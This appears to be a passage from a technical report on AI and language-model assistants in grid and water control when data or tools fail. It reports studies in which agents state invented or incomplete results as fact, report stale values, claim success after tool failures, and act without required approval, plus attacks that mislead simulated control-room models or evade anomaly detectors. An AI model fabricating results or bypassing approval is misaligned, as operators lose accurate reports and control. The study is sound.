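| 02:05 | 4.9 bar (−0.5) | 4.9 bar | 4.9 bar (−0.5) | 4.9 bar (−0.5) |
| 02:10 | 4.6 bar (−2.0) | 4.6 bar | 4.6 bar (−2.0) | 4.6 bar (−2.0) |
| 02:15 | 2.1 bar (−14.5) | nothing | 5.0 bar (0) | 4.6 bar (−2.0) |
| 02:20 | 1.9 bar (−15.5) | nothing | 5.0 bar (0) | 4.6 bar (−2.0) |

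The true pressure would have set off the alarm at 02:15, but neither filled series would have. In the series filled with the average, the main even appears to recover.

The gap itself was evidence. Suppose a burst begins in one of 100,000 five-minute intervals, or about once a year, and half of all bursts knock out the transmitter. Suppose also that the signal drops out for harmless reasons in one interval of 1,000. When the signal disappears, the probability of a burst is then

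0.5 × 0.00001 / (0.5 × 0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.005.

The probability is now 1 in 200, about 500 times higher than before. This is too low to justify shutting off the water but high enough to justify checking the neighbouring sensors. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". A model can use this evidence only if it receives a separate input that marks the value as missing.

### Inputs unlike the training data

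Distribution shift means that a model's inputs, or their relation to the quantity it predicts, differ from those in its training data. A heatwave or a broken sensor can cause it.

Models extrapolate in different ways. Suppose a region's electricity demand is 20 GW at 15 °C and rises by 0.6 GW per degree above that. The training data end at 35 °C, where demand is 32 GW. At 42 °C, a straight-line model predicts 36.2 GW, but a decision tree predicts about 32 GW, because its prediction stays constant above the hottest temperatures in its training data.

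If a lost decimal point turns 15.0 °C into 150 °C, the straight line gives 101 GW, which is obviously wrong. The tree gives about 32 GW again, which is 12 GW too high but plausible for a summer afternoon. Most of the models behind ERCOT's battery and flexible-load forecasts use decision trees, so a reasonable-looking output from them is weak evidence that their inputs were sound.

Inputs can also be normal one by one and impossible together. Take a pump's power consumption and the flow at its outlet, with a correlation of 0.95. If the readings lie *a* and *b* standard deviations from their averages, a standard measure of how unusual the pair is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

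*D*² = (*a*² − 2 × 0.95 × *ab* + *b*²) / (1 − 0.95²).

When power and flow are both 2 standard deviations high, *D*² is 4.1, below the 99% limit of 9.21. If flow is instead 2 standard deviations low, *D*² is 160. Checking each reading separately would not distinguish the two cases. The model will return an output for both, although its training data probably contain nothing like the second.

Distance checks do not help detect a stale reading that was normal when it arrived. A line flow of 412 MW is still an ordinary value hours after the link has failed, and it may still be consistent with the other inputs.

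#### Confidence that does not fall

Many classifiers give a confidence score with each answer. The score is calibrated if about 90% of answers with a score of 90% are correct, and likewise for other scores. Designers check calibration on data similar to the training data, and the score can lose its calibration when the data shift.

Models often calculate a confidence score as 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is a weighted sum of the inputs. With *s* = 2, the confidence is 88%. If a scaling mistake multiplies all inputs by ten, *s* becomes 20 and the confidence rises to 99.9999998%. In 2019, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved a similar result for a widely used type of neural network in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*.

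*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) used image, text and advertising data, not grid measurements, to compare several methods of estimating a model's confidence. With every method, the confidence scores became less reliable as the inputs moved further from the training data. Combining several separately trained networks generally worked best but did not remove the problem.

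### Load and renewable forecasting

Forecasting models use both archived data, for training, and live data, for each new forecast. Faults in either can matter.

Luo, Hong and Fang multiplied randomly chosen values in historical load data by random factors, then had four types of model forecast a year of demand (*Benchmarking Robustness of Load Forecasting Models under Data Integrity Attacks*, 2018). Support vector regression, which limits the influence of large errors, performed best, closely followed by ordinary linear regression. Fuzzy interaction regression performed worst, and the fourth model was a neural network. None gave satisfactory forecasts once the corruption became large. Using a more complex model therefore did not generally protect forecasts against corrupted historical data.

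*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) reports that an attacker could push a load forecast up or down by altering only the live temperature forecasts that the model receives from online weather services, without knowing how the model works. An accidental sensor fault is unlikely to produce the most harmful error, so this result is closer to a worst case.

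Missing inputs are a more ordinary problem. One solution is to train a separate model for each set of inputs that might still be available, but 20 inputs that can each be present or absent would require more than a million models (2²⁰). In *Towards Resilient Energy Forecasting* (2023), Stratigakos, Andrianesis and colleagues instead trained one regression model to keep its error low even when the worst combination of inputs is missing. In tests on electricity prices, load, wind and solar power, it was more accurate than filling in the missing values and about as accurate as retraining without the missing inputs. A model trained for the worst case will usually be somewhat less accurate than an ordinary model when all inputs arrive.

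Experiments that delete inputs at random can make gap filling look better than it is. Suppose a 200 MW wind farm is producing 195 MW when a storm cuts its communications. Minutes later, the wind exceeds the turbines' safe limit and they shut down. A forecast that repeats the last value received will be 195 MW too high. Randomly timed gaps will rarely coincide with such a shutdown, so these experiments will include few errors this large.

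### Anomaly detection: a broken sensor or a broken pipe

An anomaly detector learns how measurements normally behave and raises an alarm when they deviate. The alarm alone doesn't show whether the equipment or the sensor has failed, and the two need very different responses. Operators isolate the pipe if a water main has burst, but keep the water on and send a technician if a transmitter is faulty.

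The other measurements are usually enough to answer the question. Suppose a district has one inflow meter and two pressure transmitters, A and B. The table gives each input's deviation from normal.

| Input | Burst near A | Faulty transmitter A | Burst near A, with the inflow stale and B filled with its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | +12 litres per second | 0 | 0 |
| Pressure A | −0.6 bar | −0.6 bar | −0.6 bar |
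| Pressure B | −0.4 bar | 0 | 0 |

With complete data, a detector can easily tell the burst from the faulty transmitter. In the last column, the filled-in data make the burst look exactly like the faulty transmitter, so no training could teach a detector to separate them. The filled-in data would therefore point towards the wrong repair.

*Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition in which seven teams tested attack detectors on SCADA data from C-Town, a simulated water network. The attackers sometimes altered readings to hide what they had done. The winning team, which scored 0.97 out of 1, compared the readings with a hydraulic simulation, which gave it evidence beyond the patterns in the data.

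In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Erba, Taormina and colleagues measured how few sensor readings an attacker must falsify to evade a learned detector. The detector was a neural network that is trained to reproduce its inputs and raises an alarm when it reproduces them poorly. On data from WADI, a physical water-distribution testbed in Singapore, changing 4 of 82 sensor readings reduced the detector's recall, the share of anomalous data it flags, from 0.68 to 0.12.

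Replaying old but normal readings worked much less well. Unless the attacker replaced at least 95% of the inputs, the replay increased the number of alarms, because the old values no longer matched the live ones. This suggests a detector may flag a few frozen sensors but miss a server failure that freezes nearly all of them at once. The comparison is imperfect because replayed readings, unlike frozen ones, still fluctuate. A simple check for values that never change would catch the frozen server.

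### Reinforcement learning for grid control

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called an agent, by trial and error, almost always in a simulator. The agent receives the state of the grid, takes an action, and receives a reward that measures the result. After training, it produces an action for any state. "Do nothing" is normally one of the available actions, so an agent that stays passive has not necessarily detected a problem with its inputs.

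Bad data can do more harm in grid control than in forecasting, because the agent's actions change the grid while a frozen input hides the change. For example, an agent might check a line's loading every five minutes and lower a power plant's output by 20 MW whenever the loading exceeds 95%. If the reading freezes at 96%, the agent repeats the cut at every check and removes 240 MW within an hour, even if the first 20 MW was enough. The frozen line readings of January 2019 misled a conventional German controller in a similar way.

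In *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to steady the frequency after a line fault by changing the admittance of other lines (how easily current flows through them). On a simplified UK grid with 54 nodes and 114 lines, the agent reduced frequency fluctuations over ten seconds by about 53% on average across 105 single-line faults. It made them slightly worse in one minor fault.

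These results are for complete and correct inputs. The agent needs the voltage angle at each node, how fast that angle is changing, and a flag for whether the node is connected to the failed line. A real grid would have to deliver all of this just after a fault, when telemetry is under the most strain. Clock errors would also distort the angles, as they do in PMUs.

The agent also acts only once per fault, because repeated interventions would raise operating costs. If a wrong flag leads it to adjust the wrong lines, it can't correct the action when better data arrives. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested it on a full-scale grid or with several faults at once, and have not fully tested it with existing dispatch systems.

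Tests of "robustness" in this field may not involve bad data. One track of the 2020 competition *Learning to Run a Power Network* included an opponent program that disconnected lines without warning, but the agents still received accurate data about the grid. A good score there shows that an agent can cope with losing lines, but does not show whether it can cope with missing measurements.

In *An AI-Enabled Hybrid Cyber-Physical Framework for Adaptive Control in Smart Grids*, Siddique and Zafar (2025) simulated a 33-bus distribution network with false data, communication delays and measurement noise. They report that their combined local and cloud-based agents outperformed baseline methods on cost, response time, stability and a resilience index. However, to judge the effect of bad data, an engineer needs the same agent's results with and without it, because an agent can outperform other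 methods even when bad data has made it much worse.

### Training with gaps and using the network's structure

Designers can prepare a model for missing inputs by hiding some inputs during training and adding a flag to mark each gap. The model then has to learn to answer from the remaining inputs.

Training has to hide inputs together if they share a device, link or power supply, because they can all disappear at once. If training instead hides each of a substation's 20 inputs independently with a probability of 10%, the probability that all 20 are hidden together is 10⁻²⁰, so training will almost certainly never include a failure of the substation's link.

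Graph neural networks also use the layout of the pipes or lines. Each node's estimate draws on the nodes connected to it, so a working sensor at one node can partly replace a missing sensor at the next. *Reconstructing Nodal Pressures in Water Distribution Systems with Graph Neural Networks* (Hajgató, Gyires-Tóth and Paál, 2021) tested this on three simulated water networks. With sensors at 5% of the nodes, the estimated pressures had an average error of at most 5%.

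Truong, Tello and colleagues combined the two ideas in *Graph Neural Networks for Pressure Estimation in Water Distribution Systems* (2024). They varied the sensor locations at random during training so that the graph neural network would not depend on particular sensors. On a model of a large Dutch water network, its average pressure error was 1.94 metres of water, or about 0.19 bar.

Errors of this size are small enough for a general picture of the network, but they could hide a small leak. At 5 bar, a 5% error is 0.25 bar, which is larger than the drop from a leak that lowers the pressure by 0.2 bar. The error at the worst node can also be much larger than the average. If a valve is closed but the model's map shows it open, the graph network will use data from a neighbour that is no longer connected to the missing sensor.

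### Prediction intervals and why their guarantees fail

A prediction interval gives a range instead of a single number, such as 400 to 500 MW with 90% coverage. Conformal prediction is a popular method because it can put such a range around any model's output. It works as follows:

1. Set aside 99 past cases that the model did not train on.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error in each case and sort the errors.
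3. Take the 90th smallest, say 50 MW.
4. Report each new forecast as ± 50 MW.

If the new case and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model is poor, but the interval is then wide.

A sensor fault breaks the assumption that forecast errors will keep their usual distribution. Suppose the errors normally follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 30 MW, so that an interval of ± 50 MW contains the true value 90% of the time. A frozen input then adds 60 MW to every forecast. The display still shows an interval of ± 50 MW and gives no sign of the fault, but the interval now contains the true value only about 37% of the time.

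Gibbs and Candès proposed a correction in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, published in 2021. After each forecast, the program compares the interval with the actual outcome and adjusts the permitted error rate α:

new α = old α + γ × (0.1 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast α adjusts. Each miss lowers α, which widens the interval. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches 10%, however the data change.

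The guarantee does not apply to any particular hour. With γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009. Starting from 0.1, α falls below zero and the interval becomes infinitely wide only after 12 misses in a row, which is half a day for an hourly forecast. The method also needs true outcomes. If the frozen meter supplies both the input and the "actual" value, the forecast will seem right every time, and the interval will shrink.

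### Consistency checks and abstention

Physical checks can reject some impossible outputs, such as a reservoir level that rises while more water leaves than enters. They lose their value when the program that estimates missing readings uses the same physical law. If 100 litres per second enter a junction, 60 leave through one pipe, and the program fills in the second pipe's missing reading as 40, the flows will always balance, so the check tests only the program's arithmetic.

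Abstention means that a model gives no answer when its inputs don't support one. A low confidence score can trigger abstention, but the score may rise when the inputs are wrong, as the scaling example shows. A better trigger is a separate check of the inputs' age, their quality flags and whether their values are plausible together.

Designers need to look at when a model abstains as well as how often. A model that answers in 95% of the 8,760 hours in a year abstains in 438. If 70 of those abstention hours fall within the year's 88 hours of serious disturbance, the model answers in only 18 of the hours when operators need it most. This may still be better than 88 unreliable answers if operators have another way to work.

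The experiments described here used simulations, historical data or a testbed. None observed a utility's model during a real telemetry failure, so they can't show how often such failures mislead operators, or how often operators notice in time.

### Did AI fail to warn of the Iberian blackout?

On 28 April 2025, a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in mainland Spain and Portugal. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) claims that the grid had "extensive AI integration" and that its AI systems gave no early warning and became effectively unresponsive. The paper attributes this to incomplete data about fast faults and objectives that gave too little weight to stability.

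The paper does not identify any of these AI systems. Its sources for the blackout are an article on Portugal's health service, a review of the event and a market-research note. It supports part of its diagnosis with an article from 2022, three years before the blackout. It does not cite the official investigation by ENTSO-E's expert panel.

The expert panel on the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal published its findings in March 2026. The root-cause tree in ENTSO-E's briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), does not mention an AI tool as a cause or as a warning system that failed. Neither does the summary in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). Spanish operators may well have used machine-learning forecasts that day, but that would not show that such tools were supposed to detect this kind of event.

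#### What the panel found instead

The timeline below follows the slides and POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a trade-press analysis of the full report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power oscillates. Operators damp the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises voltages. |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltages rise. Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. |
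| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnect in several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |

This contradicts Xiao and colleagues, who describe the blackout's trigger as a loss of about 15 GW within five seconds. In the panel's sequence, a little over 2.5 GW disappeared in about 78 seconds before the systems lost synchronism. The 15 GW figure, which Spain's prime minister gave soon after the blackout, may describe the collapse that followed.

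The main problem was voltage control, which depends on reactive power, the part of the power flow that swings back and forth without delivering energy. Generators can hold down a high voltage by absorbing reactive power. Many Spanish renewable plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when output fell, absorption fell too and the voltage rose further. Some conventional plants also absorbed less than required. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator and therefore an interested party, had already blamed certain plants for failing to control voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel as calling ineffective voltage control "the key phenomenon in the incident".

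A warning at 12:32:00 would have left 79 seconds before synchronism began to fail. ENTSO-E reports that about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected at the time. Operators switched the reactors by hand and could not connect the rest quickly enough. The automatic defence plans worked as designed, but they mainly covered low frequency, not high voltage. At that stage, another alarm would have helped only if it had triggered an automatic response.

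An earlier warning might have been more useful. Voltages had varied noticeably since 10:30, and operators had seen and countered the oscillations. According to POWER, the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so a model that predicted a shortage an hour ahead could in principle have helped.

#### The data such a model would have lacked

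Xiao and colleagues have better support for their claim that the available data gave an incomplete picture. According to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026), operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators supplied. Distribution companies also had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW, mostly rooftop solar. The missing data affected human operators and conventional software as much as any AI.

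The missing solar data could have misled a forecasting model. In the last minute or so before the cascade, net load on the distribution grids rose by about 317 MW. POWER reports that the panel attributes part of this rise to rooftop solar systems that disconnected because the voltage was too high. A model that received only the net load could have treated the rise as ordinary growth in demand, when it was partly a sign of the overvoltage.

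The panel recommends better real-time visibility, and T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) lists more PMU monitoring among the proposals. Better records are also needed, because several plant owners had no fault records and, as pv magazine reports, gaps in the data kept the panel from finding the cause of some disconnections. To establish whether an AI tool failed that day, investigators would need to know which tool was running, what inputs it received and what it showed the operators.

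## Language-model assistants when data or tools fail

Unlike a forecasting model, which gives the operator a number, a language-model assistant gives a written explanation. If the explanation is well written, the operator can miss a missing reading, an old value or a failed calculation behind it. The evidence on how often this happens comes from simulations and benchmarks, not from working control rooms.

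### From a question to an answer

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) explains that this process does not enforce physical laws. The model also has no built-in way to distinguish a number that a solver calculated from one it generated itself. Many designs for power grids therefore leave the calculations to conventional software.

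Suppose an operator asks whether line A could cope with the loss of line B:

1. The model chooses a tool from a list, such as contingency analysis, and fills in a structured request with the line and the time.
2. Conventional software checks the request and runs the tool on the latest measurements. The figures are those of the earlier outage calculation: 250 MW on line A, 300 MW on line B and a factor of 0.4.
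3. The tool returns a flow of 370 MW on line A, whose limit is 400 MW.
4. The model writes a summary: line A would stay 30 MW below its limit.

Rojas and colleagues recommend adding another check between steps 3 and 4 to test the result against physical and operating limits. If the result fails, the system retries a limited number of times or returns a failure message without numbers. The operator still makes the decision, and government agencies advise against leaving safety decisions to language models.

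### Missing data and invented numbers

An agent here is a language model that calls tools repeatedly until it can answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services, and made one of the tools fail. The agents recovered and answered correctly in 46% of 2,100 such runs, and stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact in another 17%. The latter share ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B.

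The type of fault mattered more than the model:

| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Admitted failure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool returns only part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| The tool times out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| The tool denies access | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total. The correct total was $48,750. The 38.3% figure is probably too low for incomplete data, because this fault left the tool's output unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

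A SCADA query that returns data for only 12 of 20 substations could be more dangerous than one that returns an error. If each substation supplies 50 MW, the assistant would report a total load of 600 MW instead of 1,000 MW. The query tool could prevent this by comparing the number of values returned with the expected number and withholding the total if they differ.

Checks on the finished answer are less effective. Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model and ordinary code that looked for the answer's numbers in the tools' output. Wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for partial data, because the sum of an incomplete set of rows still matches the rows the agent received. An instruction never to invent values reduced the overall rate to 13.7% but did not help with partial data, because an agent that hasn't detected a gap won't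 treat its answer as invented.

### Old values reported as current

An assistant can report stale data even when the telemetry works. Suppose an operator asks at 14:05 for a line's flow and gets 412 MW. At 14:20, the operator asks whether the line has room for another 50 MW. The assistant can query SCADA again or reuse the 412 MW from earlier in the conversation.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether assistants look information up again when they should, using 1,864 conversations with a short, medium or long pause before the last question. Human judges decided when a new lookup was needed. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, models did little better than guessing without time stamps, and none reached 65% even with them. Prompts helped most models only slightly, while additional training was more promising. These scores measure agreement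 with human judges, not the accuracy of the answers, and newer models may do better. A control-room system could avoid the problem by having ordinary software delete live values from the conversation once they pass their age limit.

Caches, which store results for reuse, can cause the same problem. Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, asked an agent where a grid could supply a new load. When it used a DeepSeek model, the agent left out the load's reactive power in 5 of 10 attempts on each of two test grids. It detected the mistake and sent a corrected query, but the conventional software that managed the cache ignored reactive power when comparing queries and returned the old results.

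Investigators need to separate errors caused by stale data from those caused by bad reasoning because they require different fixes. *ChurnBench* (2026), a test with changing business data, checks each wrong answer against the facts as they stood when the agent retrieved them. If the answer was correct then, the error came from stale data.

### Conflicting sources

When the meters at the two ends of a line read 412 and 330 MW, an assistant that reports "about 370 MW" hides the conflict and gives a value that neither meter measured. The operator would be better off with both readings, their times and a statement that they conflict.

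*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. Accuracy ranged from 14% to 46% when sources conflicted, and from 33% to 75% when a tool only changed the format of its output. Some of the "conflicts" were only incomplete or differently formatted data, and a wrong answer does not prove that the model blended two sources.

Every task also had a correct answer that the agent could reach, for example by retrying or cross-checking. If a control room has only two meters and they conflict, the assistant may have no way to work out the correct reading. It would then have to report the conflict and stop, which this benchmark does not reward.

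### Continuing after a tool has failed

A failed tool creates a further problem if the assistant reports success anyway. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) isolated this problem with 100 tasks in which a required tool had already failed, including some in which a user pressed for a result. Agents required to have evidence for each claim made far fewer false reports, and most of their responses were still useful.

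An assistant cannot always tell whether a tool call failed. Suppose it sends an approved command to lower a power plant's output by 20 MW, and the confirmation never arrives. If only the confirmation was lost, repeating the command will lower the output by 40 MW in total. If the command was lost, assuming it succeeded will leave the output unchanged. The assistant needs to read the plant's actual output before repeating the command or assuming it worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that common benchmarks leave out missing or delayed responses and responses that do not match the real state of the system.

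According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, includes an error flag that tools can set when they fail and that the connecting software should pass on to the model. Like a SCADA quality flag, it helps only if the failure is detected and the flag is passed on. For example, if a query returns only 12 of 20 substations and the tool does not detect the omission, it will not set the flag.

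### An assistant for the Greek grid

In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, published in September 2026, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos tested an assistant with several of these faults. It worked on a digital twin, a computer model fed with measurements, of the Greek transmission grid, with 35 buses and 46 lines. The language model could only propose actions. A separate program, the governance layer, enforced four rules:

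1. Only nine approved tools can run.
2. A request cannot exceed a fixed number of steps, normally five.
3. A tool with side effects needs the operator's approval.
4. Every number in the results must come from the backend, meaning the databases and conventional software behind the assistant.

For the fourth rule, the layer gives each result a label, such as F1 for "412 MW, line flow, 14:05". The model writes "the line carries F1", and the layer inserts the value. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the model's text and shows a standard summary instead.

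In the main test, Mylonas and colleagues ran each of 118 tasks five times with a fairly small model, Mistral-Nemo 12B. On ordinary questions, the model chose the right tool with the right settings in 96.5% of runs. It completed 93.7% of all tasks. In a second test, with four models, none of the 1,416 runs broke a rule. This is strong evidence for these tasks, but it does not establish that the same would hold in live operation. The checks took only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

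A further comparison removed either the governance layer or the language model. Each version completed 354 runs:

| | Full system | Language model without the layer | Layer with a keyword-based program instead of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool on ordinary questions | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |
| Answers whose numbers the backend supported | 100% | 39.2% | 100% |
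| Runs with unapproved side effects | 0 | 45 | 0 |

Without the layer, all 45 runs that required approval went ahead without it. None of these runs could have operated equipment, because the tools with side effects only started outage simulations and forecasts. The 39.2% figure reflects the combined loss of the fact labels, the prepared summaries and the layer's other controls. In a narrower test on numerical tasks, Mylonas and colleagues removed only the summaries and the final check on numbers, and 93.2% of answers still had supported numbers.

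The keyword-based program could not do the twelve multi-step tasks, which lowered its total, but it handled 48 of the 50 single-step questions (96%). The language model completed 94% of its runs on those questions in the main test. A simple menu may therefore be as reliable as the language model for routine requests, although keywords work unusually well on these questions because they came from templates.

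#### Missing data, failed services and corrupted measurements

In the main test, the full system handled missing data correctly in 47 of 50 runs. In the other three, the model reported the data as unavailable without checking. The version without the layer invented values in all 30 missing-data runs. When a backend service failed, the full system reported the failure in all 40 runs.

The rule for incomplete data is fairly loose, however. The layer withholds an answer only if fewer than half of the expected values are present, so 13 of a day's 24 hourly readings are enough. If the missing hours include the evening peak, the reported maximum will be too low. The layer adds a warning to summaries that it flags as incomplete, but it does not correct the maximum.

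The simulation tools were stricter in that they never replaced a missing measurement with zero and, if the power-flow calculation found no solution, they reported the result as unavailable instead of "no violations".

Only two tasks involved corrupted measurements, one with entries that were not numbers and one with implausibly large or small values. In the main test's ten runs of these tasks, the bad values reached the operator only in summaries marked as implausible or incomplete. Both faults are easy to recognise. The tests did not include a reading frozen at an ordinary value, which would be much harder to catch.

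#### Correct numbers for the wrong question

In 11 of 310 runs on ordinary questions, the model retrieved the wrong data or used the wrong settings. For example, it gave solar output instead of wind, or results for the neighbouring hour. These numbers came from the backend, so they satisfied the fourth rule. The answers also showed the source and time of the data, so an attentive operator could notice the mistake. Mylonas and colleagues have not yet tested whether operators notice such mistakes, and people who trust the assistant may not check.

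### A correct copy of a wrong measurement

A number that the assistant copies correctly from the backend is still wrong if the measurement behind it was wrong. In the earlier example, the assistant reported that line A would carry 370 MW after the loss of line B. Suppose line A's reading had frozen at 250 MW while the real flow rose to 290 MW. The flow after the outage would then be

290 + 0.4 × 300 = 410 MW,

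which exceeds the 400 MW limit. The assistant would have chosen the right tool, the calculation would have been correct, and no rule would have been broken by the false reassurance.

The backend's own simplifications can have the same effect. The Greek digital twin divides the total measured load equally among the 20 loads in its model. If the real load is concentrated around one city, the calculated line flows can be far off even though the total is right.

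A second program that checks the assistant's proposal does not help if it reads the same bad data. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated requests to let solar plants feed more power into a local grid whose voltage was already near its upper limit. An attacker falsified the telemetry to make the voltage look lower than it was. A conventional safety check, including tests for bad data, approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Adding a check that took its voltage readings from customers' meters, which the attacker could not alter, reduced this to 3.1%. The added check also rejected 22% of the safe requests, all of them within 1% of the limit.

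These requests were chosen to be close to the limit and the data was deliberately falsified, so 95% is not a failure rate for ordinary operation. But accidental errors can also mislead both programs. In Xia's tests with language models, incorrect records of which electrical phase a solar plant was connected to led to unsafe approvals. The models often, but not always, compared the data with customers' meters without being told to.

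Benchmarks for grid assistants rarely test how they respond when data or tools fail. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) measures whether agents support their claims with evidence and whether they stop a search for dangerous outages too early. According to Xia, PowerAgentBench varies the state of the grid but never gives the agent false evidence.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of five language models running a simplified, simulated nuclear plant. The models had different roles, including senior operator and safety adviser. An attacker sent them misleading messages over several turns, and a session counted as a failure if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions.

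With four different models, between 8.7% and 12.1% of the sessions ended this way. The models failed in different sessions. About a third of the 149 sessions ended in failure with at least one model, but none did with all four. The same set of added safeguards could make one model safer and another less safe. A utility that replaces the model behind its assistant therefore cannot assume that its old test results still apply.

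The contrast with the Greek study arises partly because Mylonas and colleagues counted violations of rules that software enforced, while Lee and colleagues measured what happened to the plant. The simulation used by Lee and colleagues also had fixed rules and required a simulated supervisor to approve higher-impact actions, but teams still lost safety functions. Restricting an assistant to permitted actions doesn't ensure that those actions are safe in the circumstances.

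The failure rates apply to persistent deception, so they do not predict how often a broken sensor would mislead such a team. But a false message and a false reading pose a similar problem, because the team must decide which of several contradictory reports to believe.

### How the designs differ

*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes eGridGPT, a platform from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) connects language models to conventional solvers. The similarly named *Grid-Mind* (2026) is a separate system for studying new grid connections. *Grid-Agent* (2025) goes further towards control by proposing switching and other actions to relieve overloads and voltage problems.

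| System | How the model gets its results | Check on the model | Grid data |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGridGPT | It writes code that runs existing grid tools | Simulation in a digital twin, human review | Simulator with recorded control-room data |
| GridMind | It calls optimisation and contingency solvers | Checks on the solvers' results | Test grids with 14 to 300 buses |
| Grid-Agent | It calls solvers and proposes actions | A second agent tries out the actions in simulation | Test grids with 14 to 69 buses |
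| Greek digital twin | It chooses from nine approved tools | Four enforced rules, approval for side effects | 35-bus model with recorded measurements |

Mylonas and colleagues found no description of a mechanism that blocks forbidden actions in eGridGPT or GridMind, but they note that one could still exist. eGridGPT lets the model write code, which makes it more flexible than a fixed list of tools would. This also makes the model's actions harder to check in advance, because there are far more possible programs than requests to nine tools.

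The published tests are also easier than real operation. Tsybina and colleagues point out that GridMind's test grids have practically unlimited transmission capacity, so lines do not overload. They built a typical agent and tested it on grids with realistic limits. It could answer the two simplest types of question on grids with up to 1,000 buses, but it failed when asked to test the loss of single lines and generators near a new load. Its recommendations did not consistently match the solver's numbers, even when the solver had worked correctly.

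One proposal for eGridGPT could make bad data harder to spot. Choi and colleagues suggest training a generative model to fill in missing measurements for state estimation. If an assistant uses these values, data described as "from the backend" may have been generated rather than measured.

The other proposal is a display that selects the most relevant information for each question or alarm, so that operators don't have to search the eight or so monitors on a typical desk. This could save time in an emergency, when a large grid operator may receive more than 100,000 alarms a day. But if the assistant reads a frozen value and also chooses what appears on the screen, it may leave out the reading that contradicts its answer. Operators would still need access to the original displays to check the answer.

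## What operators do when displays, alarms and advice conflict

An operator who checks an AI assistant's answer against the original displays may find that the two disagree, and may have only minutes to decide which to believe. A blackout in 2003 and an oil spill in 2010, both well documented, show how such decisions go wrong, although both involved conventional software without AI. In each case, control room staff received correct evidence early and explained it away.

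### Recognising a familiar pattern

Experienced operators rarely list every possible explanation and compare them. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, describe their thinking with the recognition-primed decision model, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed by studying firefighters:

1. The operator notices cues, such as an alarm or an unusual flow.
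2. The cues bring to mind a similar past situation, which suggests what is happening and what to do.
3. The operator imagines the result of that action, and on a grid may also test it with contingency analysis.
4. If the result looks acceptable, the operator acts. If not, the operator considers the next option.

In one of their examples, one of three parallel lines is out of service and the other two are each at about 70% of their limit. The operator estimates that losing another line would load the last one to 140% of its limit. Contingency analysis gives 134.8%. The operator's estimate is slightly too high because it assumes that all the lost flow moves to the remaining line, while the calculated figure implies that about 93% does. An operator who can make this estimate would notice the error if an AI adviser reported 90%.

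The second step is the weak point because once a familiar explanation comes to mind, people tend to look for evidence that supports it and discount the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. This does little harm when the familiar explanation is right, as it usually is, but it becomes dangerous when a rare fault produces the same cues as a common one.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

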